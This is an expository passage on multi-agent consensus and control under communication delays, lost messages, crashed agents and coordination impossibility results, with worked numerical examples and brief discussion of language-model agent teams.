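A cosine that lags by a quarter of a cycle is a sine. The two sides therefore match if ωτ = π/2 and ω = λ, which gives

τ = π / (2λ).

At this delay, the agents push hardest just as the disagreement passes through zero, because they are reacting to its last peak. The swings die out if the delay is shorter and grow if it is longer. As the delay increases, the pattern with the largest eigenvalue, λmax, becomes unstable first, so the team is stable if the delay stays below π/(2λmax). Olfati-Saber and Murray introduced this limit, called the delay margin, to the study of consensus in *Consensus problems in networks of agents with switching topology and time-delays* (2004).

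In the ring of ten agents, λmax is 4, and the corresponding pattern puts neighbours on opposite sides of the average. The delay margin is π/8, or 0.39 seconds. In the complete network, λmax is 10, so the margin is 0.16 seconds.

The number of links does not explain this difference. A star, in which one hub is linked to each of the other nine agents, has fewer links than the ring, but its λmax is also 10, so it has the same margin as the complete network with its 45 links. The hub reacts strongly because it responds to nine agents at once and adds up the nine corrections.

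A designer can find a safe delay without knowing the whole network. Olfati-Saber and colleagues note that no eigenvalue exceeds twice the largest number of links any agent has. If no robot has more than four neighbours, λmax is at most 8, and any delay below 0.196 seconds is safe at a weight of 1.

### More links at the same margin

A dense network can tolerate as much delay as a sparse one if its agents react less strongly to each neighbour. If every link in the ring has a weight of 0.25 and every link in the complete network has a weight of 0.1, λmax is 1 in both, and both tolerate a delay of 1.57 seconds. Without delay, the complete network still converges about ten times as fast, because its λ2 is 1 and the ring's is 0.095.

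This advantage changes with the delay. The table shows how long each network takes to cut its disagreement to a tenth, calculated from the long-run decay rate of the slowest-fading pattern of disagreement.

| Delay | Ring | Complete network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 s | 2.3 s |
| 0.3 s | 23 s | 1.4 s |
| 1 s | 22 s | 7.2 s |
| 1.5 s | 105 s | 105 s |

Close to the margin, both networks are equally slow, because both have a pattern with eigenvalue 1 that barely fades. Well below the margin, a little delay speeds them up, because the agents respond to the larger disagreement of a moment ago and so correct more strongly than the current disagreement requires. *On dual-rate consensus under transmission delays* (2025) cites a controller that uses this effect, adding delay on purpose to reach consensus sooner.

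The more strongly agents react to each other's messages, the less delay they can tolerate. Extra links reduce this tolerance only if they make the reaction stronger. If messages arrive late, the team can therefore reduce the weights on its links instead of removing links. This slows the team down but keeps the routes by which information spreads.

### When extra links slow every message

So far the delay has been the same in every network. If agents share a radio channel with a fixed bandwidth, each new link can slow down all the messages. Ballotta, Jovanović and Schenato (2021), in *Optimal Network Topology of Multi-Agent Systems subject to Computation and Communication Latency*, study this case. Their agents form a ring, and random disturbances keep pushing them apart. Each agent hears the *n* nearest agents on either side, and every measurement arrives after a delay of

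τ = *f*(*n*) × τmin,

where *f* describes how the delay grows. In the simplest case, *f*(*n*) = *n*, twice as many neighbours mean twice the delay.

The disturbances never stop, so Ballotta and colleagues measure how far the agents remain from their average instead of how quickly they reach it. For disturbances of unit strength, a pattern with eigenvalue λ has a variance of

(1 + sin(λτ)) / (2λ cos(λτ)).

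The variance is large when λ is close to zero, because the agents barely correct for disturbances. It also grows without bound as λτ approaches π/2, where delayed corrections make the pattern unstable. The variance is smallest when λτ is about 0.74, a little under half of π/2. That minimum is 1.53τ, so delay limits accuracy even when the agents react with the best strength.

More links help at a fixed delay because they bring the eigenvalues closer together, so one weight comes nearer to suiting every pattern.

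Applying the formula to ten agents, with τmin at one second and the best equal weight in each network, gives the average squared distance of an agent from the team average:

| Neighbours per agent | Same delay for all networks | Delay grows as √*n* | Delay grows as *n* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 1.58 | 2.24 | 3.17 |
| 6 | 1.44 | 2.50 | 4.32 |
| 8 | 1.39 | 2.79 | 5.57 |

If the delay is constant, more neighbours are always better, though most of the gain comes from the first extra pair. If the delay grows in proportion to *n*, agents do best with only their two nearest neighbours. If it grows with the square root of *n*, four neighbours are slightly better than two.

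Ballotta and colleagues conclude that the centralised design, in which every agent uses data from all the others, is generally suboptimal when delays increase with the number of links. The best number of neighbours depends on how the delay grows, not on τmin. A radio that halved every delay would halve every number in the table, but the same row would still be best in each column.

*Can Decentralized Control Outperform Centralized?* (Ballotta, Jovanović and Schenato, 2021) splits the variance into a part due to the network, which falls as agents get more neighbours, and a part due to latency, which rises. The paper proves this split for a ring of simple agents, and its computations show a similar trade-off in other two-way networks and for agents with momentum. *Faster Consensus via a Sparser Controller* (2023) extends the argument to speed. If delays increase fast enough with the number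 of links, a sparse network also reaches consensus sooner than a complete one.

The results depend on a simple controller that reacts in proportion to the differences it receives. A delay might harm an agent less if the agent predicts where its neighbours are now, as the delivery robots did in the event-triggered scheme. Ballotta and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether similar trade-offs exist for other kinds of local controller.

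### When delay only slows agreement

Delay can't destabilise every team. An agent usually knows its own current state, even if its neighbours' states arrive late. *On dual-rate consensus under transmission delays* credits Atay with analysing agents that compare their own current state with their neighbours' old ones.

When agents use their own current values, the ring of ten no longer has a delay limit of 0.39 seconds. At a weight of 1 and a delay of one second, agents that compare their own old values with their neighbors' old values swing further and further apart. Agents that use their own current values still converge, though they take 16 seconds to cut disagreement to a tenth, up from 6 seconds without delay.

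The two rules differ in where they allow an agent to end up. If an agent with one neighbour uses its own current value and a weight *w* between 0 and 1, its next value is

(1 − *w*) × own current value + *w* × neighbour's old value.

This is an average of two values that some agent has recently held, so the result can't fall outside the range of recent values. Repeated averaging then narrows the range. If the agent uses its own old value in the comparison, the update is

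own current value + *w* × (neighbour's old value − own old value).

The agent has calculated a change for one situation and applied it in a later one. Its own old value now has a negative weight, so the result can fall outside the range.

System administrators call this the difference between a relative and an absolute command. Suppose two agents both see that eight servers are running and ten are needed. If each requests two more, the system ends up with twelve, but if each requests a total of ten, it ends up with ten, whichever request arrives first.

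The argument about the range also applies to agents that act at irregular times without a common clock. Olfati-Saber and colleagues trace the study of this asynchronous agreement to Borkar and Varaiya and to Tsitsiklis, Bertsekas and Athans. In the standard form of the result, agents converge if each always gives its own current value at least a fixed share of the average, none uses information older than a fixed limit, and information keeps flowing through a connected network. The limit may be an hour or a week, and the agents don't have to know it. Without a limit on age, they could keep averaging with one another's starting values and never agree.

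Agents that compare their own current values with their neighbors' delayed ones can miss the exact average. Put three agents in a line, with 12 in the middle and 0 at both ends. The average is 4. At a weight of 1 and a delay of one second, the agents agree on 5.14, because the end agents keep reacting to the middle agent's high starting value after it has begun to move. An agent's influence on the result is proportional to 1 + *d*τ, where *d* is its number of links and τ is the delay. If agents also use old values for themselves, they keep the average at 4 but reach agreement only if the delay stays below a margin. A team that only needs to agree should therefore use current values. A team that needs the average has to keep the delay below the margin or use a more elaborate method.

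### Momentum and changing delays

Vehicles can become unstable even if they know their own present state. A vehicle that controls only its acceleration can't stop at once, so it may coast past the positions of all the others. *The Most Exigent Eigenvalue* (Cepeda-Gomez, 2018) compares two rules for how such vehicles react to differences in position and speed.

When all information is delayed, including an agent's information about itself, the largest Laplacian eigenvalue again sets the margin. With the gains on position and speed both at 1, the formulas give margins of 0.32 seconds for the ring of ten and 0.15 seconds for the complete network, slightly below those for agents without momentum.

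The other rule uses the agent's own current state and divides the reaction by its number of neighbours. With the same gains, the ring tolerates a delay of 1.35 seconds. Part of the improvement comes from the division, which weakens the reaction. If agents divided the reaction but used old information about themselves, the ring would tolerate 0.52 seconds, so current information more than doubles the tolerable delay but does not remove the limit. The limit of 1.35 seconds is also safe for every other connected network of any size.

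Delays in real networks change over time and differ between links. *Average consensus problems in networks of agents with delayed communications* (Bliman and Ferrari-Trecate) gives conditions under which agents still reach the exact average when the delays are bounded but otherwise unknown. *Dynamic Consensus for Mobile Networks* (Spanos, Olfati-Saber and Murray, 2005) presents an averaging algorithm that tolerates arbitrary delays that differ between links. *Dynamic Feedback for Consensus of Networked Lagrangian Systems* (Wang, 2017) describes a controller for mechanical systems such as robots that tolerates unequal, unknown delays, provided each delay stays constant. Under one of the two rules that Cepeda-Gomez studies, switching between networks can make a team unstable even if each network is stable on its own.

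### Old information in language-model teams

In Du and Chan's framework, the time a model takes to answer acts as delay, and its instructions to fast controllers stay in force until its next answer arrives. If the model takes 20 seconds per answer and begins the next one immediately, each instruction takes effect when its information is 20 seconds old and expires when that information is 40 seconds old.

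If the instruction sets how fast the agents move to reduce their disagreement, the correction in each interval responds to the disagreement one interval earlier, as in the two-agent calculation at the start of the section. The team is stable only if the correction over 20 seconds is smaller than the disagreement it responds to, so the agents must correct less than 5% of that disagreement per second. With a model that answers in 10 seconds, they could correct twice as fast. A slow supervisor can therefore work safely if its corrections are gradual and the controllers handle urgent ones.

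Du and Chan recommend using Lyapunov–Krasovskii functionals, a standard set of tools, to bound the effect of latency. Cepeda-Gomez criticises this approach as extremely conservative because it can rule out delays that a system would tolerate. That caution may be acceptable when a supervisor behaves unpredictably. For Du and Chan, the field's central open problem is the widespread lack of formal stability proofs for systems with a language model in the loop.

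For language-model agents without fast controllers, delay can either slow agreement or cause instability. In a debate, an agent knows its own latest position, but the statements it reads from others may be old. If it always moved to a point between the positions it knew about, delay could only slow the debate down. But in Dhayalkar's measurements, some models moved away from a peer's view, so the argument about the range doesn't cover them. Agents that order changes to something they share, such as the number of servers, are closer to the case with a delay margin. They can avoid that limit by stating the result they want instead of the change, as long as they agree on the result.

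*LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems over Wireless Networks* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that reliable delivery doesn't prevent agents from using old information, because an update may arrive intact after the receiver has already reasoned from the previous state. In one of the paper's applications, a roadside agent sees a pedestrian hidden from a car by another vehicle. The agent's message is useful only if it arrives before the car has to decide. How fresh a message must be depends on the receiver's next step, which can't be determined from the network's record of delivered packets.

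The coding agents that Mediratta and colleagues studied had a fast link, but they had not read most of their messages when they made their first edit. A message that crosses the network in a millisecond can still be ten minutes old by the time an agent reads it, if the agent checks its inbox every ten minutes. Measurements of delay should therefore run from when a fact changes to when the receiver acts on it.

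Hu and colleagues propose measuring how such a delay affects a task by running the task with a given message available, then again with it withheld or delayed. The difference in outcome is the message's value. A program could learn from these tests to predict which messages should get a fast link. In their simulated case study of connected vehicles, choosing messages and network resources together led to more completed tasks than adjusting either alone. That supports joint planning, but it doesn't show how much delay a team can tolerate before its corrections become unstable.

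A test of the delay margin would have to keep the model, network and instructions the same and vary only the age of the information. At the margin, the theory predicts swings that repeat after about four times the delay, so messages that are five minutes old should produce a cycle of about twenty minutes. Growing disagreement alone would be weak evidence that delay was the cause, because the GPT agents that Flagg and Hernandez-Vargas tested also drew apart in two late rounds, even though they had received every message on time.

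## Lost messages and broken links

In *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues (2004) study how many lost messages a vehicle can tolerate when it navigates by wireless sensors. They count long delays as losses because a message that arrives too late to act on is useless. For a quantity whose errors grow unless corrected, there is an exact limit on losses. Agents that only average their values have no such limit, but losses can change the value they agree on.

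### The critical loss rate

Take the cart and pole again, with camera A and driver B. A's messages can now hold as many digits as it likes, but the channel loses each one with probability *p*, independently of the others. Whenever a message arrives, B knows the lean to within about 1 mm, the accuracy of the camera. Every loss multiplies B's error by *a*, so after *j* losses in a row the error is *a^j* mm. (Draughts add to the error but don't change the limit.)

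The chance that exactly the last *j* messages failed to arrive is (1 − *p*) × *p^j*. Multiplying each chance by the squared error and adding up the results gives the mean squared error:

(1 − *p*) × (1 + *a*²*p* + (*a*²*p*)² + (*a*²*p*)³ + …).

Each term in the second bracket is *a*²*p* times the one before, so the sum is finite only if

*p* < 1/*a*².

With *a* = 1.5, the loss rate must stay below 0.444. B's typical error (root mean square) is 1.2 mm at a loss rate of 0.2 and 2.4 mm at 0.4, but 7.5 mm at 0.44.

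Sinopoli and colleagues proved that such a threshold exists and that it has exactly this value for a single quantity. *Intermittent Kalman Filtering* (2013) explains why there can be only one threshold. A receiver on a good channel can imitate a worse channel by discarding messages at random, so if it can cope with the worse channel, it can cope with the better one.

When several patterns of motion grow, the loss rate must be below 1/λ², where λ is the growth factor of the fastest-growing pattern. The minimum data rate instead depends on the sum of contributions from all the growing patterns. For two patterns that grow by factors of 1.5 and 2 per step, the loss rate must be below 0.25. Staying below this limit is enough if every message reveals all the quantities, but the limit may be stricter if B has to combine several messages to work them out.

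The limit also assumes that B adjusts how much weight it gives each message. Because camera readings are noisy, B normally moves its estimate only part of the way towards a new reading. After a long silence, its estimate is unreliable, so B should move almost all the way. In an example from Sinopoli and colleagues in which errors grow by a factor of 1.25 per step, a receiver that adjusts like this tolerates a loss rate of up to 64%. By their formula, a receiver that always uses the weight suited to a channel that loses no messages tolerates only 55%.

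### Why most runs look fine

At a loss rate of 0.5, above the limit for *a* = 1.5, the mean squared error is infinite. Yet B usually knows the lean quite well:

| Messages lost in a row | Share of the time | Error | Share × squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 mm | 0.50 |
| 1 | 25% | 1.5 mm | 0.56 |
| 2 | 12.5% | 2.3 mm | 0.63 |
| 5 | 1.6% | 7.6 mm | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.05% | 58 mm | 1.62 |
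| 20 | 0.00005% | 3.3 m | 5.27 |

The error is 5.1 mm or less 97% of the time. But the last column keeps growing, because each further loss halves the probability and multiplies the squared error by 2.25. The rarest events therefore contribute most to the average, and a short test would probably miss them.

The calculation above follows the derivation in Censi's *Geometric remarks on Kalman filtering with intermittent observations* (2009). Censi doubts that the threshold marks a real change in behaviour. The average unsquared error is finite as long as *a* × *p* is below 1, which here means loss rates below 0.667. At a loss rate of 0.5, that average is only 2 mm. The error also settles into a stable long-run distribution at any loss rate below 100%.

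A stricter measure of error gives a lower threshold for the loss rate. Ranade and Sahai calculate the limit for any power of the error when the channel loses B's commands instead of A's readings, a problem they say Elia and co-authors were among the first to study. With *a* = 1.5, keeping the average fourth power of the error finite requires a loss rate below 0.198. Higher powers give more weight to rare, large errors, so the choice of power depends on how much worse a large error is than a small one.

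A real pole may have no sharp limit. Suppose it falls over once B's error passes 50 mm, which takes ten losses in a row. On average this happens after about 2,000 steps at a loss rate of 0.5 and about 16,000 at 0.4. The pole eventually falls whether the loss rate is above or below the threshold, and a lower rate only makes it last longer. An engineer would do better to calculate the expected time to failure than to check only that *p* is below 1/*a*².

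### Loss and limited bits together

If A can send only R bits per step, a message divides B's error by 2^R if it arrives, while the pole's motion multiplies the error by *a* either way. In each step, the squared error therefore changes on average by a factor of

*a*² × (*p* + (1 − *p*) × 2^(−2R)),

which must be below 1. Minero, Franceschetti and colleagues (2009), in *Data Rate Theorem for Stabilization Over Time-Varying Feedback Channels*, prove that for a single quantity this condition is both necessary and sufficient, even if disturbances can be arbitrarily large. Without loss it reduces to the data-rate theorem, and with unlimited bits it reduces to *p* < 1/*a*².

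For *a* = 1.5, the table compares this minimum with the rate A would need if the only effect of loss were that fewer bits arrived.

| Loss rate | Minimum bits per step | 0.585 / (1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.585 | 0.585 |
| 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.650 |
| 0.2 | 0.855 | 0.731 |
| 0.3 | 1.138 | 0.836 |
| 0.4 | 1.877 | 0.975 |
| 0.44 | 3.489 | 1.045 |

Loss does more harm than the lost bits alone would suggest, because B's error grows during a gap and the next message has to correct the added error. At a loss rate of 0.44, A needs more than three times as many bits as the simple estimate, and at 0.45 no number of bits is enough. In the model, A sends a whole number of bits in each step, so it needs one bit at a loss rate of 0.2 and two at 0.3 or 0.4.

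Minero and colleagues assume that A learns whether each message arrived, which takes one bit of feedback. Without it, A can't know which interval B is working with, just as the delivery robot didn't know that its correction was lost. *Stabilization under shared communication* (2008) also cites earlier work in which acknowledgements made a crucial difference to how engineers should design the controller and how much loss it could tolerate.

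### Losses that come in bursts

Real losses often come in bursts, for example while a truck stands between two robots. Coviello, Minero and Franceschetti, in *Stabilization Over Markov Feedback Channels*, analyse a channel that switches at random between a working state and an outage. During an outage nothing arrives, and in each step the channel recovers with probability *q*. Every further step of an outage multiplies the chance that it is still going on by 1 − *q* and the squared error by *a*². With unlimited bits, the condition is therefore

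*a*² × (1 − *q*) < 1.

For *a* = 1.5, *q* must be above 0.556, so outages must last less than 1.8 steps on average. How often outages begin does not affect this limit.

Two channels can each lose 10% of messages, yet only one may keep the mean squared error finite. On the first, the losses are scattered and *a*²*p* is 0.225, well below 1, so the error is finite. On the second, outages last five steps on average, with an average of 45 working steps between them. Here *q* is 0.2 and *a*² × (1 − *q*) is 1.8, so the error is infinite. B would be better off on a channel with 40% scattered loss, even though that channel would lose four times as many messages.

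To judge a link, an engineer therefore needs to know how long its outages last, and whether they have a maximum length, as well as its average loss rate. The mean squared error becomes infinite only because outages in this model have no maximum length. If a backup link always took over after five missed messages, B's error could never exceed 1.5^5 = 7.6 mm, apart from what the draughts add.

### Averaging over unreliable links

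Agents that average their values don't drift apart during a gap, because their values change only when messages arrive. Suppose the three agents in a line again start at 0, 6 and 12 with a step size of 0.25, and each link has a 20% chance per round of failing in both directions at once. Each link then has 80% of its usual effect on average, so the outer agents' expected distance from 6 is multiplied by 1 − 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.80 each round, compared with 0.75 without failures. The agents still reach agreement if links fail 90% of the time, but the expected distance takes about 91 rounds to fall to a tenth of its starting value, compared with eight rounds without failures.

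The general condition is that the network must be connected on average, meaning that the links with any chance of working would connect all the agents if they all worked at once. Hatano and Mesbahi, and later Kar and Moura, proved results of this kind for independent random failures. This fits Moreau's result for two-way links, because each of these links works again sooner or later.

The agents also keep the right average, because when a link fails in both directions, neither agent moves. The average changes when only one direction fails. Say agent A holds 0, agent B holds 12, and each moves halfway towards any value it receives. If both messages arrive, both agents move to 6. If A's message gets lost, A moves to 6 but B stays at 12. If both messages then arrive in the next round, the agents agree on 9 instead of 6.

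If each direction independently loses 20% of its messages, the agents settle on exactly 6 in two-thirds of runs. The typical error over all runs is 1.8. The errors cancel over many runs, but a team usually averages its values only once. If one direction loses more messages than the other, the errors don't cancel, because the agent whose messages get through more often has more influence. If nothing from A ever reaches B, both end up at 12.

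### Repairing the average with running sums

One solution starts from a method called push-sum or ratio consensus. Each agent stores a number *y*, which starts at the agent's value, and a number *z*, which starts at 1. In every round, an agent with one neighbour keeps half of each number and sends the other half to that neighbour. It then adds the numbers it receives to the halves it kept, and estimates the average as *y*/*z*. For A and B, the two *y*s add up to 12 and the two *z*s to 2, so the estimates should settle at 12/2 = 6.

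This works only if nothing is lost in transit, a condition that *On the Convergence Rate of Average Consensus and Distributed Optimization* (2016) calls mass preservation. If A's first message is lost, half a unit of *z* is lost with it, and the agents settle on 12/1.5 = 8.

The repair is for each agent to send the total of everything it has ever sent to its neighbour, not just the latest half. The receiver subtracts the last total it received and adds the difference to its own numbers. If a message fails to arrive, the next total includes its content. Here is the same example with running sums, in which A's first message again gets lost:

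| Round | Totals A sends (*y*, *z*) | Totals B sends (*y*, *z*) | A's *y*/*z* | B's *y*/*z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 0/1 = 0 | 12/1 = 12 |
| 1 | 0, 0.5 (lost) | 6, 0.5 | 6/1 = 6 | 6/0.5 = 12 |
| 2 | 3, 1 | 9, 0.75 | 6/0.75 = 8 | 6/1.25 = 4.8 |
| 3 | 6, 1.375 | 12, 1.375 | 6/1 = 6 | 6/1 = 6 |

In round 2, B receives the total (3, 1). It has received nothing before, so it adds the full amount, including the half unit of *z* that was lost in round 1. One round later, both agents have the exact average.

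*Distributed Algorithms for Consensus and Coordination* (2011) tests a loss-tolerant method in which each agent estimates the average from the ratio of two numbers, *y* and *z*. When links dropped 1% of packets, each agent's ratio quickly reached the right average, although *y* and *z* never settled. This is because a loss holds back part of both numbers until a later message delivers it, which changes *y* and *z* but not their ratio.

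Agents don't need to know whether their messages arrived, but *Exact Average Consensus over Unreliable Directed Networks with HARQ Feedback* (2022) notes that each must know how many others it sends to, and that the totals grow without bound. In the example, the *y* totals grow by 3 per round once the agents agree, so they reach about three million after a million rounds. This adds only a few digits to each message, but a program with fixed-size numbers would eventually overflow or lose precision. Each agent also has to store its own two totals and, as *Resilient Average Consensus with Adversaries via Distributed Detection and Recovery* (2024) explains, the last two totals it received from each neighbour that sends to it.

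Like the request for ten servers in total instead of two more, a running sum also does no harm if it arrives twice.

### Crashed agents

Running sums can't recover what a crashed agent never sent. Suppose agent 3 in the line of three crashes after one round of ordinary averaging, when the values are 1.5, 6 and 10.5. The other two keep averaging and settle on 3.75. This is higher than their own original average of 3, because agent 3 had already pulled agent 2 upwards, but lower than the original average of all three, which was 6.

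If agent 2 crashes instead, agents 1 and 3 can't reach each other. Whether the survivors stay in contact depends on the network's vertex connectivity, κ, which is the smallest number of agents whose removal splits the network. A network stays connected after any *f* crashes if κ is at least *f* + 1, because splitting it takes at least κ crashes. If κ is *f* or less, the crashed agents could be ones whose loss splits the network.

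| Network of ten agents | Links | κ | Crashes it always survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Star | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Ring | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Ring with five links across | 15 | 3 | 2 |

In a complete network, the survivors stay linked however many agents crash, but surviving a few crashes takes far fewer links. For a network to survive *f* crashes, every agent needs at least *f* + 1 neighbours, since otherwise it would be isolated if all its neighbours crashed. A network of ten agents therefore needs at least 10 × 3 / 2 = 15 links to survive two crashes, and the ring with five links across has exactly that many.

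These figures are worst-case guarantees. A ring survives two crashes if the crashed agents are neighbours, and a star survives any number of crashes as long as the hub keeps running.

### What separated groups can do

When a network splits, the actions each group can safely take depend on whether the groups can reconcile them later. Averaging is safe because exchanges within a group never change the total. Suppose four agents hold 0, 4, 8 and 12, and a broken link separates the first two from the last two. The groups settle on 2 and 10. Once the link returns, they continue to 6, the correct average. Coding agents can similarly keep working on separate branches, though they may face a harder merge afterwards.

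When only one group should take an action, the groups need a rule they can follow without contacting each other. Otherwise, both groups might assign the same delivery to one of their robots, and two robots would set out. A common rule allows a group to act only if it contains more than half of the whole team. Two groups can't both have a majority, so at most one of them acts. In a team of ten, a group needs six agents to act. The team can therefore lose four agents and carry on, but if it splits into five and five, neither group may act.

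The majority rule requires agents to know the size of the original team, and it leaves the smaller group idle. The team can keep both groups working by assigning each robot its own part of the building in advance, to serve whatever happens to the network. However, nobody then covers an area whose robots have crashed. These schemes let each robot act without knowing what the others are doing, so they are not enough when an action is safe only if everyone takes part.

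### Resending, repeating and holding

A team can respond to losses by resending messages, sending every message more than once or carrying on with the last value received. The costs differ:

| Method, at 20% independent loss | Extra messages | Extra delay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resend after a failure | 25% | At least one round trip per failure | Slow on a long link |
| Always send two copies | 100% | None | A burst can destroy both copies |
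| Hold the last value | None | None | The value gets out of date |

Resending works well for facts that stay true, such as the sorting requirement that A had to pass to B, because a delay does little harm. Apart from acknowledgements, it adds only one message for each one the channel loses. Resending an old reading of the leaning pole is pointless, because A was going to send a newer, more useful one anyway. Acknowledgements can also get lost, so A will sometimes resend a message that B already has, and no number of acknowledgements can make both agents certain that their messages arrived. Hu and colleagues warn that language-model agents on wireless links can end up with inconsistent information when one of them misses a shared update.

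Sending two copies lowers a loss rate of 20% to 4% without any waiting, provided the losses are independent. But it can take more bits. With *a* = 1.5, the joint condition requires at least 0.62 bits per copy, or 1.25 for both, compared with 0.855 for a single message. At a loss rate of 50%, a single message fails however many bits it has, while two copies reduce the loss rate to 25% and succeed with 1.95 bits in total. Repetition is therefore most useful when the loss rate is near or above the limit for a single message. Spacing out the copies protects them against short bursts of losses, but if the first copy fails, B has to wait for the second.

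Holding the last value needs no extra communication, but whether it helps depends on the situation. Suppose the pole leans by 4 mm and B's command to the cart's motor removes the lean exactly. If the next command gets lost and the motor repeats the old one, it pushes the upright pole 6 mm the other way, whereas doing nothing would have left it upright. In a steady wind that adds 2 mm per step, however, B sends the same command every time. If one gets lost, repeating the last command keeps the lean at 2 mm, while doing nothing lets it grow to 5 mm. *To hold or to zero* (2009) compares the two strategies for randomly disturbed systems and finds that neither is always better. The choice depends on the loss rate and on how much weight the designer gives each objective.

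When B is estimating a quantity, it can do better by predicting the current value than by holding the last one it received. The filter that Sinopoli and colleagues study calculates how the quantity should have changed since the last message, as the delivery robots did with their planned routes. If the filter's model of the system is right, no other estimate based on the same messages has a smaller mean squared error.

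A held value is most dangerous when its sender has crashed. If agent 2 in the line of three keeps using agent 3's last value of 10.5, agents 1 and 2 will both converge to 10.5, as if agent 3 were still running but its value never changed. Held values therefore need an expiry time, which can be calculated from the growth factor. With *a* = 1.5, an error of 1 mm grows to 7.6 mm in five steps and 11.4 mm in six, so if B can tolerate an error of 10 mm, it should stop relying on a reading after five steps.

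## Joint action that requires certainty

A robot whose last reading has expired can usually do something safe by itself, such as stop. Agents A and B, whose services must both switch to a new data format at noon, have no safe action to take alone, because each needs to do whatever the other does. Gray's *Notes on data base operating systems* (1978) describes the same problem with two generals on separate hills. They win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone loses. Their messengers have to cross the valley between the hills, where the enemy may catch them.

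### Why no exchange is long enough

Confirmations only pass the doubt back and forth, because whoever sends the last one doesn't know whether it arrived.

Cleverer rules don't help. Suppose that under some set of rules, A and B always make the same choice, and at least one exchange ends with both switching.

1. Take the last message that arrives in that exchange. Say it goes from A to B.
2. Now suppose the channel loses this message and all later ones. A receives exactly what it received before, so it still switches.
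3. The rules guarantee that both agents make the same choice, so B must also switch, without the message.
4. The exchange therefore works with one message fewer. Repeating the argument removes every message.

B then switches after hearing nothing. But B also hears nothing on days when no switch is due, so it would switch on those days too, and the rules would require A to join it. The only rules that guarantee joint action are useless, because under them the agents either never switch or switch whenever the channel is silent.

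The proof doesn't depend on how often messages get lost. Even if the channel loses only one message in a billion, a guarantee has to cover the case where a message is lost.

### The knowledge that joint action needs

Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, explain the problem in terms of what agents know about each other's knowledge. When A's message arrives, B knows about the switch. When B's confirmation arrives, A knows that B knows. Each further message adds one more level of knowledge, but common knowledge requires all the levels at once. Halpern and Moses prove that generals who are certain to attack together must have common knowledge of the attack. They also prove, as *Common knowledge revisited* recounts, that when delivery is not guaranteed, messages can't make anything common knowledge that wouldn't have become so without them.

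Some tasks need only a fixed number of levels of knowledge about what others know. In a puzzle that Halpern and Moses discuss, two children have mud on their foreheads, and each can see only the other's. Their father announces that at least one child is muddy and asks whether either can prove that she is muddy. Both say no. Each then realises that the other would have said yes if she had seen a clean forehead, so when he asks again, both say yes. Both children already knew that at least one of them was muddy, but from the announcement each learned that the other knew it too. Telling each child privately wouldn't have helped. A message in a channel that everyone visibly reads can therefore achieve more than the same message sent to each agent privately.

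Most practical tasks need less than common knowledge. Halpern and Moses describe weaker versions for agents that only have to act within a certain time of each other, or eventually. If the two services may switch up to a minute apart, a channel that always delivers within a minute is enough. If they only have to switch eventually, A can keep resending until a copy gets through.

Engineers can often redesign the change so that a one-sided switch does no harm:

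1. Each service learns to read both formats but keeps sending the old one.
2. It tells the other service that it is ready.
3. It starts sending the new format once it hears that the other service is ready.

A lost message now only delays the change, because the old format still works. Each agent needs to know only one thing about the other.

### Making failure rare

If a one-sided switch would do harm, the agents can at least make one unlikely. Suppose the channel has an independent 10% chance of losing each message. A sends six copies and switches at noon, and B switches if it receives at least one. The chance of losing all six is 0.1^6, or one in a million. If a one-sided switch costs $10,000, the expected cost is one cent per attempt.

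Confirmations don't remove this risk. If A switches only after hearing from B, and B also sends six copies of its confirmation, B can end up alone instead of A. B switches when it gets the order, and one time in a million none of its confirmations reach A.

If an outage destroyed every copy in one out of every thousand attempts, the failure rate would stay at about one in a thousand no matter how many copies A sent.

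### When a small doubt matters

If A sends six copies of a message, A can be almost certain that B has it, but the copies do not create common knowledge. In *The Electronic Mail Game*, Rubinstein (1989) constructed a case in which rational agents fail to act together even after many confirmations.

Suppose the two services need to switch to a new format on some days, with a probability of 0.49, and only A knows which days. (The probability comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*.) On those days, A's program automatically sends B a message, B's program confirms it, A's program confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message gets lost. Each message has a 10% chance of being lost. Each agent then chooses whether to switch. If both switch, each earns 10 points on a day that needs it and nothing on any other day. An agent that switches alone loses 12 points,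 and an agent that stays with the old format gets 0.

On a day that doesn't need a switch, A has nothing to gain from one, so it stays. That settles what B should do if it hears nothing, which in turn settles what A should do if it gets no confirmation:

| Situation | Chance that the other agent stays | Expected points from switching |
|---|---|---|
| B has received nothing | at least 91% | at most −10.1 |
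| A has sent one message and received nothing | at least 53% | at most −1.6 |
| B has received one message, then nothing | at least 53% | at most −1.6 |
| A has received one confirmation, then nothing | at least 53% | at most −1.6 |

If A receives no confirmation, either its message failed (10%) or the message arrived and B's confirmation failed (90% × 10% = 9%). The probability that A's message failed is therefore 10/19, or about 53%, and in that case B has received nothing and stays. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the agents never switch, even after a hundred confirmations.

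The doubt matters here because an agent loses more by acting alone than it gains by acting together. If that loss were below 9 points, A would do better to switch after its first message, provided B switches on receiving it, and the chain of reasoning would stop there. Turning off the confirmations would also help, because A would then face only a 10% risk that B had heard nothing, and switching would earn it 7.8 points on average. Automatic confirmations do harm in this game because a missing one makes A think it more likely that B heard nothing.

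Changing how the agents learn about the situation can also restore coordination. In *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003), a mediator informs both players in the same way, and they can coordinate if messages fail rarely enough. But *Faulty Communication* finds that Rubinstein's result still holds with more realistic timing and more than two players.

One objection is that real agents don't reason like this. A person who saw seventeen confirmations would surely switch, and so would anyone who expected that person to switch. The result depends on agents reasoning through every step of the chain, back to the case in which B has heard nothing. Language-model agents seem unlikely to reason that far, and in the experiments below they fail for simpler reasons.

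### Slow or crashed

Agents that need to agree on a decision, but not to act at the same moment, face a different obstacle if one of them may crash. When delays have no upper limit, the others can't tell a crashed agent from a slow one. *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1982) proved that in this case every deterministic protocol for agreeing on yes or no can run forever, even if at most one agent crashes and no message gets lost.

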